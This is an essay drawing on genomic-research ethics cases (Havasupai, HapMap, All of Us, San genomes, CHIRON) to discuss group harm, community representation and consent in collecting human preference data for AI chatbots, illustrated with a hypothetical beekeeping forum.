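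A clear form and fresh permission for each new use would probably have prevented the breach of trust, but not necessarily the stigma, since 100 fully informed donors could still have agreed to a study that embarrassed the other 550 members. Written consent also does little if nobody enforces it. Kabata describes a Canadian case from the 1980s in which the leaders of the Nuu-chah-nulth and every donor signed consent forms for arthritis research. The researcher took the blood with him when he moved to Utah and then to Oxford, where other scientists used it for unrelated studies of viruses and population genetics.

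### Why ethics review can miss group harm

Arizona State University's ethics board approved the schizophrenia research. The Common Rule requires American boards to weigh the risks to a study's subjects against the benefits to those subjects and to knowledge. But under the same passage (45 CFR 46.111), boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Waeiss and colleagues write that the United States is the only country to prohibit ethics committees from considering such consequences.

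The scope of this rule's exclusion is debatable. If a government used the migration findings to dispute the tribe's land rights, that would be a long-range effect of applying the knowledge. But an elder's distress on hearing the findings doesn't involve applying them, so a board could arguably count it. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, notes that boards regularly consider risks to people outside a study. It recommends that boards try to reduce such risks, including stigma from a study's results, when they are more than minimal. Boards can ignore this advice, though, and follow only the text of the rule.

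Research on samples or data without identifying details may never reach a review board. SACHRP accepts that publishing such work can harm a community, but leaves that problem to sponsors, institutions, researchers and journal editors. In the Havasupai case, some samples went to other laboratories with labels that began "HAV". Markow argued that the label did not identify any individual, which may be true, but it did identify the tribe. Around 200 of the tribe's 650 members had given blood, so readers could easily take a result for the "HAV" samples as a result for the whole tribe.

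Consent forms often omit psychological and social risks too. Drabiak-Syed cites a review of 139 studies that used stored biological material. Nearly all the study documents mentioned the physical risks of giving a sample, but fewer than half mentioned any psychological or social risk, and only 29% mentioned discrimination.

### The 2025 debate over the rule

In 2025 Carolyn Chapman and colleagues argued in the American Journal of Bioethics for revising the Common Rule. They wanted researchers and review boards to consider group harm systematically, and researchers to tell prospective participants about it. They also thought group interests should affect when a board may waive consent. Fifteen commentaries and an editorial accompanied the printed article.

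Chapman and colleagues gave as one example a 2019 study that used UK Biobank data to look for genetic variants associated with same-sex sexual behaviour. Watson, Cadigan and Ellis explain that Chapman's group chose it to show the potential for harm to LGBTQ+ communities. The example also showed that broad consent is poor preparation for research on traits only loosely connected to health.

Right after the study came out, an app called "How Gay Are You?" began offering users a genetic score on the website GenePlaza. Its makers withdrew it after an outcry. Borsa, Miyagi and colleagues (2024), in *The New Genetics of Sexuality*, do not accept that the app was just a rogue misuse of responsible science.

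In *Genome Studies Must Account for History*, Ganna, Verweij and colleagues (2019) reply to critics that a UK Biobank committee approved the study and that they sought input from advocates for the LGBTQIA+ community. Neither precaution prevented the app. The Broad Institute opinion piece *Seeking justice in the age of genomics* criticises the regulations for not requiring on-site ethics oversight of such research, even if it could harm marginalised populations.

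Waeiss and colleagues, who wrote the editorial, share these concerns but think review boards are the wrong tool. Boards are overburdened, and their members often lack training. They are also poorly equipped to predict the later consequences of research or to deal with the partnerships between universities and companies that are common in AI. There isn't strong evidence that complying with a board's requirements protects participants. Waeiss and colleagues prefer reviews tied to research funding, like the one at Stanford. The European Research Council has a similar process, and writes researchers' promised precautions into the grant agreement when a project raises complex ethical issues. Waeiss and colleagues admit that such reviews take a lot of experts' time and could be reduced to a checklist.

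Watson and colleagues give another reason to doubt that boards could assess harm to the group in advance. Harms such as discrimination, criminalisation and eugenics mostly happen outside the research and after it. This fairly describes the danger from the 2019 study, but it fits the Havasupai case less well, because anyone could have seen the problem by comparing the schizophrenia proposal with Martin's letter to the tribal council. Boards are probably worth keeping for harms of that kind, even if they can't predict what strangers will do with a published result.

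Chapman and several co-authors replied in *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025) that their main goal had been to start a discussion about what, if anything, to do about group harm. That goal is more modest than the "large changes" to review boards that the editorial attributes to them.

This dispute has limited bearing on AI developers because the Common Rule ordinarily doesn't cover privately funded annotation, so a better rule would leave most preference collection untouched. Developers could more easily copy reviews that are tied to funding. A company could withhold a project's annotation budget until the team has written down what could go wrong for the community and what it will do about it. The company could then put those promises into its agreement with the community, much as the European Research Council does with grants.

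### What could go wrong with preference data

SACHRP suggests that boards describe a risk to outsiders by how likely, large and foreseeable it is, and by how directly the research would cause it. A developer with a list of possible harms from preference data could rate each one the same way. The list here is partly inferred from genomic and social research, because the evidence on AI is uneven.

A hypothetical forum has 3,000 beekeepers who argue constantly about whether to use chemicals to treat their hives for mites. A developer wants to pay 200 of them to compare answers and then train a chatbot for the forum on the results.

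The chatbot might caricature beekeepers. Even a slight preference for folksy answers could cause this, because tuning can enlarge a majority. If a folksy answer and a plain one were equally likely before training, and 55% of the annotators' choices favour the folksy one, the ideal model tuned with β at 0.1 would give the folksy answer about 88% of the time. The stereotyping that Peter and Devlin describe is some evidence of this harm in AI, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is when a community supplies its own data.

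It can also be hard to say what counts as demeaning. Kabata recounts a dispute over a 2010 publication of genomes from the San people of southern Africa. San organisations objected to terms such as "bushmen", and the scientists replied that the participants had chosen the terms. The developer should ask a range of beekeepers what outsiders usually get wrong about them, and later test the model for those mistakes.

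Preference records could also expose a community's internal disputes. If the developer publishes the comparisons with each annotator's years of experience and whether they sell honey, readers can work out which kinds of beekeeper disagree about mites, and a pesticide company would find that useful. Removing names wouldn't help much, for the same reason it didn't with the "HAV" samples.

The evidence for this harm comes from research on people, not on AI. *Ethical challenges in qualitative sociology*, a literature review, found that some sociologists had withheld analyses to avoid worsening existing conflicts. *Ethical guidance for conducting health research with online communities* reports that the British Psychological Society asks researchers to consider how a study could affect a group's cohesion and trust, and suggests leaving the community unnamed.

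Secrecy can also do harm, since the sociology review found that anonymising data can silence people such as activists and critical workers. Beekeepers who refuse to use chemicals may want everyone to know how many of them there are. The developer also needs some of these details to check whether the chatbot serves both camps. It would probably be best to collect the details, keep them private, and ask both camps what to publish.

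Someone could use the same data to influence members or impersonate them. A reward model trained on beekeepers' choices predicts which answers beekeepers will like. An advertiser could use it to score 20 versions of a message and post only the highest-scoring one. A model tuned on the data might also write posts that pass for a member's.

It is unclear how much preference data would add to this danger. People can like an answer without being persuaded by it, and a general-purpose model might already imitate beekeepers well enough without the data. The developer could test the risk of impersonation fairly easily by asking members to tell real posts from generated ones, first with the original model and then with the tuned one. If the tuned model fools many more of them, the developer has a good reason not to release it publicly. "How Gay Are You?" shows how quickly outsiders can find uses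 for published results that the researchers never planned.

Evidence from AI research is stronger for the risk that a chatbot could present one camp's view as the forum's. Even if it described the chemical-users' view accurately, it would misrepresent everyone else. The preference collapse that Raheja and Pochhi discuss would have this effect, and Wu and Bodhwani's calculation shows that a good match to the forum's overall figures wouldn't rule it out.

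The Havasupai case suggests why forum members might mind. The migration finding was especially confusing to the Havasupai because it came from their own blood. If the developer advertises a chatbot as "trained by beekeepers", its answers about mites may seem to have similar authority. New members will probably ask it the most questions, and they may never learn that other members disagree about mites. If they adopt the chatbot's view, the other view could become rarer.

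Here is how a developer might rate the four harms for this forum before talking to anyone.

| Harm | Probability | Magnitude | Foreseeability | Directness | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricature of beekeepers | High | Low | High, if members are asked | Direct | Test for the mistakes that members name |
| Exposure of the dispute about mites | Medium | Medium | High | Direct, if the developer publishes the data | Keep details about annotators private |
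| Persuasion or impersonation | Unknown | Medium to high | Medium | Indirect, since someone else has to misuse the model | Test before release; restrict access to the reward model |
| One camp's view presented as the forum's | High | Medium | High | Direct | Recruit from both camps; check answers for each |

Members should then correct the table, because they know things that the developer doesn't. For the Havasupai, a developer would probably not have listed the burial of blood as an issue. But 32 of the donors had died by the time of the settlement, and Drabiak-Syed reports that recovering and burying their blood was crucial to the tribe. The ratings would also differ between communities, since a caricature that may only annoy beekeepers could put a persecuted minority in danger.

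Sometimes researchers should stop all or part of a project because of the assessment. *Ethical guidance for conducting health research with online communities* reports advice to avoid research on sensitive topics when the risks are high and researchers have little control over them. For a preference study, this might mean leaving a subject out of the prompts.

### How preferences differ from genes

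The Havasupai could not choose or change their DNA, and a finding about their ancestry applies to their grandchildren too. DNA is also stable enough to identify people long after they give a sample. Drabiak-Syed notes that researchers can link stored data to a donor using only 75 single-letter variants and a reference sample.

Beekeepers, by contrast, can change their minds about mites, and those who dislike the chatbot can leave the forum. Harm from preference data should therefore generally be less lasting, provided that the developer keeps the model up to date. Otherwise the chatbot could keep recommending a treatment years after the forum's members have rejected it. Genomic researchers don't face this problem with DNA, and a developer can't easily remove outdated preferences from a trained model.

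Many preferences are also public before a developer arrives, so collecting them will often reveal less than genetic research does. Anyone can read beekeepers arguing about mites, but studying the Havasupai's genes required a sample. Even if every post was already visible, a developer might still reveal something members didn't know, such as that 58% of them disagree with the moderators. Members also may not think of a forum as public just because outsiders can read it, and the guidance on online communities advises researchers to find out whether they do.

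The risk is also greater because annotators can choose whichever answer they want the model to give, whereas donors can't change their genotype to get a different result. Suppose 90 of the 200 beekeepers (45%) prefer answers that recommend chemicals. If 30 more people sign up in order to promote chemicals, 120 of 230 (52%) will prefer those answers, a majority. One camp could deliberately make the chatbot misrepresent the forum this way, so the developer needs to monitor who joins and when.

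Being able to misreport also gives some protection to members who distrust the project, because they can hide their real opinions in a way they couldn't hide what a blood sample contains. But the developer may then keep collecting judgments from the community without realising that they are no longer sincere.

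## Choosing representatives and handling members who disagree

A developer who asks beekeepers to correct a list of possible harms has to decide which beekeepers to ask and what to do when they disagree. Geneticists have tried at least three arrangements: seeking permission from an existing government, setting up advisory groups for a single project, and paying members of affected groups as consultants. The consultants could argue about a study but, unlike a tribal government, could not stop it.

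### Permission from a government

A Native American tribe can refuse to let a study recruit on its land. The Tribal Collaboration Working Group's *Considerations for Meaningful Collaboration with Tribal Populations* (2018) advised the All of Us programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on working with tribes, and *NIH Reaches Out to Native Americans to Join All of Us Study* summarises the advice. NIH requires a single review board for a study, but tribes are exempt because they are sovereign. If a tribe has its own board, that board has jurisdiction before the one at the Indian Health Service, a federal agency.

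A government also outlasts the study. The Havasupai learned that their blood had been misused 13 years after the first collection, and they still had a council that could ban the university's employees. A committee that researchers had set up for the diabetes project would probably have stopped meeting long before then.

No umbrella organisation can give consent on a tribe's behalf. Lisa Brooks, who managed NIH's work on human genetic variation, describes in *NHGRI Genetic Variation Program* how she and her colleagues discussed a proposed collection of DNA samples with leaders of the National Congress of American Indians in the late 1990s. The leaders confirmed that each tribe makes its own decision. In Undark's *For Vulnerable Populations, the Thorny Ethics of Genetic Data Collection*, Krystal Tsosie, a Navajo geneticist, criticises the "magical notion" that representatives of every tribe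 could meet in one room and agree. There were 573 federally recognised tribes at the time of the article, and approval from one organisation can take months.

Someone who wants to collect "Native American preferences" would need permission from hundreds of tribes. That is a good reason to choose a narrower project, such as a chatbot for one tribe, which needs only that tribe's permission.

### An advisory group for one project

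In the early 2000s, scientists from several countries ran the International HapMap Project, which mapped common patterns of genetic variation so that others could find disease genes more cheaply. The project used DNA from 269 people, according to *Ethical and Community Issues Raised by the International HapMap Project* (2011), an account by the US genome institute, NHGRI. The donors were Yoruba people in Ibadan, Nigeria; Japanese people in Tokyo; Han Chinese people in Beijing; and Utah residents with European ancestry. None of these communities had a tribe's formal power to approve research.

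In the three places where they needed new samples, researchers consulted the community before asking any individual for consent. They wanted to hear people's concerns and give them a say in how the project collected and described the samples. In Ibadan they also went through community leaders, as local custom required. The organisers did not offer a veto, but they intended to leave if they met significant opposition. Brooks writes that consultation had to include "taking no for an answer". Brooks also reports that one population said no to the 1000 Genomes Project, which followed HapMap and consulted people in a similar way. Researchers accepted that refusal, which is better evidence of a community's power than a promise to leave.

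NIH also asked a group of American Indian doctors and geneticists whether HapMap should include a tribe. They saw no need, because every population would benefit from the map anyway, and the project left tribes out. These advisers had no authority to speak for hundreds of tribes, but that matters less for a refusal than for an agreement. A tribe that disagreed with the refusal could still ask to join later, but nobody could take back data that had already been released.

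After collecting the samples, the project set up a community advisory group in each of the three places to make sure that later research stayed within the donors' consent. The Coriell Institute, which stores the samples and distributes them to scientists, agreed to consult a group whenever a proposed use raised questions, and to withdraw a community's samples if its group asked on behalf of a substantial part of the community. Data that the project had already published would stay public. Brooks reports that, 15 years after the project ended, Coriell was still sending quarterly summaries of how scientists used the samples.

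Coriell offered each group only up to $1,000 a year. The project's timetable also reduced the earlier consultation. In Nigeria, ethics approvals took more than six months, which left less time to talk to people before sampling. The SARS epidemic limited the consultation in Beijing, and a funder's worries about delay shortened it in Japan. The laboratories also made concessions, waiting over a year and a half for the last samples.

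### How HapMap named its populations

HapMap's organisers also had to decide whether to say which population each sample came from. NIH had kept this secret for an earlier collection of 450 samples, some of them from American Indians. Scientists who used the collection had to promise not to work out which person or population a sample came from. Brooks writes that identifying even the general population seemed infeasible in 1998 but later became easy, and NIH closed the collection.

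HapMap named its populations. Anyone could have guessed them from the researchers' names and universities, so secrecy would have given donors a false sense of safety. Each community had a say in its label. Brooks says a label should be accurate, neither too general nor too specific, and acceptable to the community's members. "Yoruba in Ibadan, Nigeria" seems to meet these criteria, while "African" would be far too broad. The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium's *Population Descriptors* (2025) still tells scientists to follow HapMap's naming guidelines when they use its data.

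A narrow label also makes it easier to choose representatives. The bioethicist Jantina de Vries asked in Undark whom researchers would talk to if they wanted consent from the entire Yoruba population, which numbers more than 20 million. HapMap's researchers could talk to one community in Ibadan because they did not claim to describe all Yoruba people. Similarly, a developer could label a dataset "200 volunteers from one beekeeping forum, spring 2026" instead of "beekeepers". This label is less impressive, but the forum's members can reasonably approve it.

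*Exploring researchers’ experiences of working with a researcher-driven, population-specific community advisory board* discusses a board for research on the genetics of schizophrenia in South Africa, and says that such a board's success depends on how legitimately it represents the community. However, its account of the board's contribution comes from the research team that created the board, and those researchers are not in the best position to notice if patients don't see it as representing them.

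### Paid community experts

The consultants in the CHIRON project had the least formal power. *Cultivating Authentic Partnership*, which Kalweit and colleagues published in March 2026, describes the project, whose team built a free online toolkit to help researchers and review boards reduce group harm from biobank research. The team paid 25 community experts and four facilitators by the hour. They came from four communities: Indigenous and Pacific Islander people, LGBTQ+ people, Black people, and people with gene variants that carry a high risk of disease.

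Each community's group met seven times for 90 minutes between June and September 2023, for a total of 28 meetings. The facilitators broadly shared their group's identity and led the discussions, while the scholars provided information. In the second year, experts and facilitators reviewed the toolkit's design. In the third year, they helped analyse how researchers and oversight staff had used it at four pilot sites.

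The team reports that the experts and facilitators worked 1,026 hours over the three years. That total includes 546 hours for the facilitators, but their hours by phase add up to only 397, so the real total may be closer to 877. Either total is much more time than a developer usually spends consulting the people a model will affect.

The experts had real but limited influence. The LGBTQ+ group wanted something like a public site for reviewing researchers. The scholars dropped the idea because they feared biased reviews, but the experts kept raising it. The team eventually built a calculator that lets researchers score their own trustworthiness. The calculator would not exist without the experts, but a self-assessment gives a community much less power over researchers than public reviews would.

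On other matters, the experts did not get what they wanted. They wanted the toolkit to teach researchers directly, but the grant proposal had already committed the team to "nudges", prompts that steer people towards better behaviour. The Indigenous and Pacific Islander group listed re-consent and the return of samples among its key insights, but the team considered it infeasible to ask people already in biobanks for new consent. Kalweit and colleagues acknowledge that the experts did not have full control over the design.

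Recruitment limited whom the experts could represent. The scholars recruited through their own networks, referrals, and advertisements on Twitter/X. Some applicants were fake, and a few posed as several people, so a scholar interviewed each serious candidate for five minutes. The panel was mostly young adults who seemed to have some college education, and everyone spoke English. The team chose not to collect demographic details beyond the four categories, so nobody can measure how much the panel differed from the communities.

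People who distrust researchers are unlikely to be in a scholar's network or to answer a scholar's advertisement, but they may be the most important people to hear from in a project about harm from research. Similarly, a developer who recruits beekeepers by posting "help us train an AI" would probably miss those who distrust AI developers.

Small groups can leave out whole subgroups even when recruitment is fair. Three of the four CHIRON groups had seven experts each. If a subgroup makes up 10% of a community, seven people picked at random will include nobody from it 48% of the time. One member from a subgroup may not be enough either. Kalweit and colleagues describe misunderstandings between experts in the same group whose experiences differed greatly, and mention gay and transgender people as an example.

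Participation also fell. Of the 29 experts and facilitators, 14 attended the first design review and 11 contributed to the second. Eleven (38%) took part in the last phase, and the team thinks some identities may have lost more people than others. After the first phase, the team stopped dividing people by community. This made scheduling easier, but the team could no longer present any meeting as giving one community's view.

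| Arrangement | Source of its authority | What it could stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribal government | The tribe's own law | Recruitment on tribal land | Little formal control over research with members who live elsewhere |
| HapMap engagement and advisory groups | Promises by the project and the sample repository | Sampling, if opposition was significant; further distribution of samples | No way to recall published data |
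| CHIRON experts | A paid role in the project | Nothing | Narrow recruitment and falling participation |

A developer can use more than one kind of group. For the beekeeping forum, a paid panel could improve the prompts and an advisory group could watch what happens to the data afterwards, but neither would count as the forum's permission.

### The usual rule, and two disputes about it

Where a community has a body that can consent for it, researchers generally need consent from both that body and each participant. McNealy and Doerr stress that the community's consent does not replace the individual's. A tribe's agreement therefore never obliges a member to give blood. It is less clear whether a member can still take part after the tribe has refused. The National Research Council would have allowed this.

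The All of Us dispute was about tribal members whom the programme could recruit without asking their tribes, since researchers don't need a tribe's approval outside tribal land. Undark reports that All of Us had collected data from about 1,600 Native Americans, some of whom lived in cities. Tsosie said there had been talk of getting input from tribes during planning, but the organisers seemed to abandon the idea early on. Critics in 2018 saw recruiting in cities as a way around tribal sovereignty.

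In November 2019 USET SPF, an alliance of tribal nations, passed the resolution *Request Meaningful NIH Tribal Consultation*. It asked NIH to halt the work of any partner organisation still recruiting tribal citizens, because the alliance said this recruitment broke NIH's commitments. NIH consulted tribal leaders for nearly two years. Healthcare Purchasing News' *NIH to enhance tribal engagement efforts for precision medicine research* reports that the result included a six-month pause so that Native participants could talk to tribal leaders and then stay or withdraw.

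The pause was a sensible compromise because it gave tribes a chance to persuade their members but left the decision with each person. It would have worked better before enrolment, though, because participants who never heard about it presumably stayed in by default.

In its *Comments to NIH re All of Us Research Program* (2023), USET SPF credited NIH with banning recruitment on tribal land and keeping Native participants out of the available datasets while it worked out a plan, but complained that NIH had not fully addressed sovereignty and community protection. In its *2023 Tribal Consultation Report*, the All of Us Research Program promises not to recruit on tribal land without a tribe's explicit permission. That promise doesn't address the critics' objection to recruitment in cities.

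Later protections applied to the data. The All of Us Research Program's *All of Us TAC Presentation* (2025) describes a policy that forbids researchers to try to re-identify Native participants or the region they come from, and reports that the programme has added Indigenous people to its governance. The programme's *Working with All of Us data* warns researchers that their work can affect Native communities in cities as well as on tribal land. NIH then invited tribal leaders to another consultation, in August 2026, about using Native participants' samples in new studies, according to its notice *All of Us Research Program*.

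A Native person in Chicago surely has the right to join a health study. But once the programme running it labels the data "American Indian", the findings also concern tribes, and the programme is obliged to listen to them. Consulting hundreds of tribes at the start would have been slow, but the consultations took years anyway.

The San dispute was about which body, if any, could speak for four people. In 2009 researchers took DNA from four elderly San men in Namibia, and Nature published the analysis in 2010. Kabata reports that the researchers had approval from three universities' ethics boards and permission from Namibia's health ministry. The men could not read or write, and consented aloud on video. The Working Group of Indigenous Minorities in Southern Africa (WIMSA), a regional organisation based in Namibia, protested that nobody had asked for its approval. When the researchers didn't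 reply, WIMSA wrote to Nature's editors and accused them of "absolute arrogance, ignorance, and cultural myopia".

Vanessa Hayes, the geneticist who had obtained the consent, told Undark that she had worked in these communities for more than a decade. When she asked members whether they knew who WIMSA was, they said no, and when she asked whether they wanted it to represent them, they said "Hell no". In her view, the men's communities had decided collectively, but at the level of the band and the family.

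Hayes had an obvious interest in that answer, so it is weak evidence. WIMSA's claim was doubtful too. Kabata questions whether San people recognise the organisations that speak for them, and cites Botes's finding that San people in South Africa make decisions without consulting the South African San Council. Botes also thought the four men probably had not understood the consent process, because the researchers used English. Botes would have required the council's consent as an extra protection, although the council's remit covers only South Africa and the men were Namibian.

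Hayes argued in her defence that only the groups themselves could represent them. By that reasoning, the four men and their families could agree to research on themselves, but they could not approve conclusions about the San in general. But according to Undark, the paper used individual genomes to discuss broader communities. Researchers can reasonably seek consent from a small group if they limit their claims to that group, much as HapMap did with its labels.

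In 2017, San leaders published a code of research ethics that requires community approval. Kabata points out that it is unclear who could give this approval outside South Africa.

### Dissidents, unenrolled members and subgroups

Even leaders whom members recognise may not speak for everyone. For *Relative solidarity* (2018), Ogunrin, Woolfall and colleagues held 15 focus groups with 50 people in a mostly Yoruba-speaking community in south-west Nigeria. They asked what would influence people's decisions to join genomic research. Most of those over 30 said they would respect the decision of the oba, the community's ruler. One man said he would do so "no matter how educated I am".

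Most participants aged 18 to 30 wanted to decide for themselves. They respected the oba as the father of the community but did not feel bound by his decision, and some thought they knew more about research than he did because they could look things up online. Ogunrin and colleagues brought three older and three younger people together to discuss the difference, and the session almost became confrontational. The split did not seem to depend on education or marriage.

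This study was small, covered one community and did not use a random sample, but it shows how researchers could consult the proper leaders and still miss the views of a generation. Holding separate groups for men, women, older people and younger people probably helped reveal these differences, because a young woman may not contradict her elders in front of them. Women over 30 also said that their husbands must approve their participation, while men of that age talked of discussing it with their wives. Researchers who rely on permission from the head of a household may never hear from some of the people concerned.

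McNealy and Doerr raise three difficult cases but leave them largely unresolved: people who aren't formal members, people who reject the community's government, and people whose interests conflict with those of the official representatives. The rule about two consents helps more with some of these cases than with others.

Someone who rejects the tribe's government can refuse to take part even if the government has consented. If it has refused and they want to take part, they can speak for themselves but cannot consent for the tribe.

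The All of Us working group advised that each tribe determines its own membership, which can't be inferred from genetics. Someone with a tribe's ancestry who isn't enrolled in it could join a study as an individual, but researchers shouldn't count them as a member unless the tribe does.

The right to refuse does not protect a subgroup from a harmful finding or model, so researchers should also consult the subgroup separately, before the community decides. If the subgroup expects serious harm, researchers could leave out the part of the study that would cause it, even if the leadership has approved the whole study.

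### Who may rate

Nobody seems to have tested these rules on preference data, so applying them there involves a good deal of guesswork. Raters should match the claim that the developer wants to make. Suppose a tribe agrees to a chatbot for its health clinic, which also treats unenrolled relatives and spouses from outside the tribe. The developer asks 200 patients to compare formal answers with casual ones:

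| Raters | Number | Prefer formal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled members | 160 | 72 (45%) |
| Other patients | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| All patients | 200 | 108 (54%) |

Patients as a whole prefer formal answers, but the tribe's members don't, and both results are correct. If the chatbot is meant to suit everyone who uses the clinic, all 200 people should count. If the developer wants to say what the tribe's members prefer, only enrolled members should count, and the tribe decides who is enrolled. The developer should agree on the purpose before seeing the results, because otherwise it could easily pick whichever result is more convenient.

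Former members are the difficult case for the beekeeping forum. Some left because they disliked the moderators, and the moderators banned others. They know the subject and may have strong views on what is wrong with the forum. The developer could interview them about possible harms without counting their ratings as the forum's.

### If the community refuses but a member is willing

A tribe that refuses a preference study should be able to stop the developer from recruiting people because they are members, training a model to represent the tribe, or using its name. It should not be able to stop members from doing ordinary annotation work, because their opinions about whether a chatbot's email sounds polite belong to the tribe much less than their genes do, and a ban would cost them income.

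An exception applies to knowledge that isn't the member's alone to share, such as the details of a private ceremony. The developer should leave questions about such knowledge out of general annotation work if it knows the community objects to them.

A tribe's refusal still applies if its name is later removed from the data. NIH's experience with its unnamed DNA samples is a warning that outsiders may later work out what a label concealed. Preference records could be even easier to trace to a community if annotators write comments in their own dialect or mention local people.

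Forum moderators have a weaker claim to speak for their members. A member of a beekeeping forum doesn't need the moderators' permission to rate an AI's answers about mites on another site, but the developer can't describe those ratings as the forum's preferences.

### When a user rejects the community's standard

Disagreement can also appear after the model is in use. Suppose most forum members want the chatbot to suggest chemical-free mite treatments first, but a beekeeper who has lost two hives asks for the dose of a legal chemical treatment. The chatbot could mention the forum's preference and still answer the question. It shouldn't imply that the forum recommends the chemical, or that every member opposes it.

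This resembles the attitude of the younger Nigerians, who accepted the oba's position but still wanted to make decisions about their own bodies. A community's standard could govern what the chatbot says on the community's behalf, while users keep control over choices that mainly affect themselves. These choices aren't always easy to separate from ones that affect others. Even this beekeeper's choice could affect a neighbour, because mites can spread between their hives.

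A standard that protects other people should be harder to set aside. If a tribe decides that its chatbot must not describe a ceremony, one user's objection doesn't remove the other members' interest in keeping it private. The chatbot should still tell the user that the tribe set the restriction and where to challenge it. Otherwise the user may blame the technology for a political decision that members could change.

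### Recording dissent

Genomic repositories offer a useful precedent for keeping track of disagreement. In 2004, Coriell required scientists who wanted to contribute samples from named communities to document how they had consulted people and why they had chosen particular representatives. The scientists also had to summarise the views of the people and groups they consulted. The repository and its review board received this record.

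A developer could keep a similar record and add a few things that matter for preference data:

- how many people the developer approached, and how many declined or left, for each subgroup that members consider important;
- each objection in words that the objector has approved;
- what the developer changed in response, or the reason for changing nothing;
- the prompts that people refused to judge, and why.

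Refusals matter because a standard comparison doesn't record them, which can distort the result. Suppose 200 beekeepers compare two chatbot answers about mites. The first gets 100 votes and the second 70, while 30 people think the chatbot shouldn't answer at all. If the developer deletes those 30 replies, the first answer appears to have 59% support, though only half of the beekeepers chose it. Adding a button for "neither, and here is why" would solve most of this problem.

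A record of dissent could expose the community's disputes, so representatives could see the full record with names removed, while outsiders could see only a summary. Dissenters should choose whether the summary includes their arguments.

### Signs that representation has failed

Some failures are visible early enough to correct.

- **Members don't know the body that speaks for them.** The developer can check by asking 20 members picked at random. If none of them has heard of it, probably fewer than 14% of all members have. Someone other than the developer should ask, and preferably before there is a dispute.
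- **The body's remit doesn't match the people in the dataset.** The South African San Council had no remit over Namibians, and a promise about tribal land didn't settle a complaint about cities.
- **The developer chose the representatives after another body refused.** Even if the second body is genuine, the developer was probably looking for someone who would agree.
- **Nobody disagrees.** In the Nigerian study, a meeting with only the elders would have made the community look much more united than it was. Complete agreement among 3,000 beekeepers would be even stranger.
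- **Representatives can change the wording but never the plan.** The CHIRON experts at least won a version of the feature they wanted. A panel that has lost every argument about what to build is mainly there to edit.
- **One group stops coming.** A falling total matters less than who has left. If the remaining beekeepers all use chemicals, the developer should recruit replacements from the other camp, and ask those who left for their reasons.

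## Agreeing the terms of use

Once a community has people who can negotiate for it, they have to settle what a developer may do with the data. Each annotator also needs to know these terms before agreeing to take part. Genomic projects use three main kinds of individual consent, and some add controls that the community exercises as a group. Preference data probably need both individual consent and community controls, because choices that make sense for each annotator can together produce a model that misrepresents the group.

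### Specific, broad and dynamic consent

Specific consent covers one narrowly defined study. Donors know roughly what they are agreeing to, and researchers must ask again before any other use. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, consider this unworkable for biobanks, whose samples go to many later studies.

Broad consent costs much less because researchers go back to donors only if a new use falls outside the kinds of research described on the form. However, donors may not realise how much a general description includes. In *From biocolonialism to emancipation*, a review of research with Indigenous Australians, Soares, Hedges and colleagues (2023) add that broad consent does not protect a community from stigmatising findings.

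Broad consent can also leave people feeling ignored. *Informed consent in genomic research and biobanking* (Tindana, Depuur and colleagues, 2020) reports discussions about consent to genomic research with 126 people in Ghana, including participants, people who had refused and ethics committee members. Participants generally accepted broad consent but expected to hear what became of their samples. One man said that when two people set a trap, the same two should go and inspect it. Committee members were more sceptical and wanted researchers to justify broad consent each time. Some residents had refused to join because an earlier team had taken their blood and never reported back.

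Dynamic consent lets participants renew or change their choices over time, usually on a website. In the strict version that Bruns and Winkler criticise, researchers ask every donor about every new study. The CHRIS health study of about 13,400 people in northern Italy uses a looser version. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* that participants agree to broad areas of research but to quite specific rules about access and sharing. They can later change some answers, such as whether CHRIS may share their data through outside databases. Other answers are required to join. For example, participants must acknowledge that they will gain no money.

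Few people use this flexibility. Only 22 CHRIS participants changed a choice between 2011 and 2018. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2023) tested an Australian consent website with heart patients and their families in *Evaluation of CTRL*. Of those invited when they joined the study, 15.5% registered, compared with 11.8% of those invited afterwards. Nobody came back to change a choice. The team emailed 50 people who had asked to know when researchers shared their data, and none logged in again.

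Some people do care how their samples and data are used. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, covered 18,212 people in a genetic screening project. They could answer ten optional questions about future uses, and 23.5% did, while the rest gave broad consent. Of those who answered, 78.2% would let universities use their samples and data, but only 33.7% would let companies do so. More than half (57.5%) wanted to know each time the project shared their information.

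Most of the people who skipped the questions had never opened the page. When the page was a step in enrolment, 75 of 86 people answered, as did all 132 who enrolled with a member of staff beside them. The low response therefore seems to have depended a lot on where the questions were. A developer should put important questions, especially those about commercial use, in the sign-up process rather than in a settings menu.

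Bruns and Winkler doubt that more choices make people more autonomous. They imagine a donor who rejects a study because he pressed the wrong button, or because a woman leads it. They would rather keep consent broad, tell donors about new studies and let them withdraw. That seems right for small changes in how preference data is used, such as retraining the same chatbot on the same records. Their approach is less convincing if a developer wants to sell the reward model, because many of the Australians who trusted universities would have refused companies.

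Letting participants choose among detailed options also creates an administrative burden, as *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* notes. This burden matters more for preference data than for most genetic research. If 200 beekeepers can each say yes or no to five uses, there are 32 possible combinations of answers, and the developer has to track which records it may use for each purpose.

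Worse, the people who permit a use may differ from those who don't. Suppose 90 of the 200 beekeepers prefer answers that recommend chemicals for mites and 110 prefer answers that don't. If half of the first group (45 people) and a fifth of the second (22 people) allow commercial use, the developer can train a commercial chatbot on 67 people's judgments. Two-thirds of those people prefer answers that recommend chemicals, although most of the 200 don't. The chatbot would then misrepresent the forum even though the developer had respected every annotator's wishes. It would be better if the community decided on commercial use first, and each member then chose whether to take part on those terms.

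### Controls that a community can hold

Soares and colleagues describe several ways to give a community its own say. In a study of rheumatic heart disease, a committee of three Indigenous investigators could reject changes to the research plan. In some biobanks, committees of Indigenous representatives also review applications to use Indigenous donors' samples. Some researchers favour treating samples as loans, so that donors and communities keep ownership and researchers must discuss with them whether anyone else may have access. Communities can also review findings before publication.

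In the CHRIS study, an internal committee handles access to data and samples. *Legal issues in governing genetic biobanks* reports that a separate evaluation committee, which includes participants, considers major changes. CHRIS also publishes its policies on what happens if the study closes and on sharing any revenue from the research, though participants expect no money for themselves. A preference project could similarly separate individual pay from shared revenue, with wages for annotators and a share of any income for the community.

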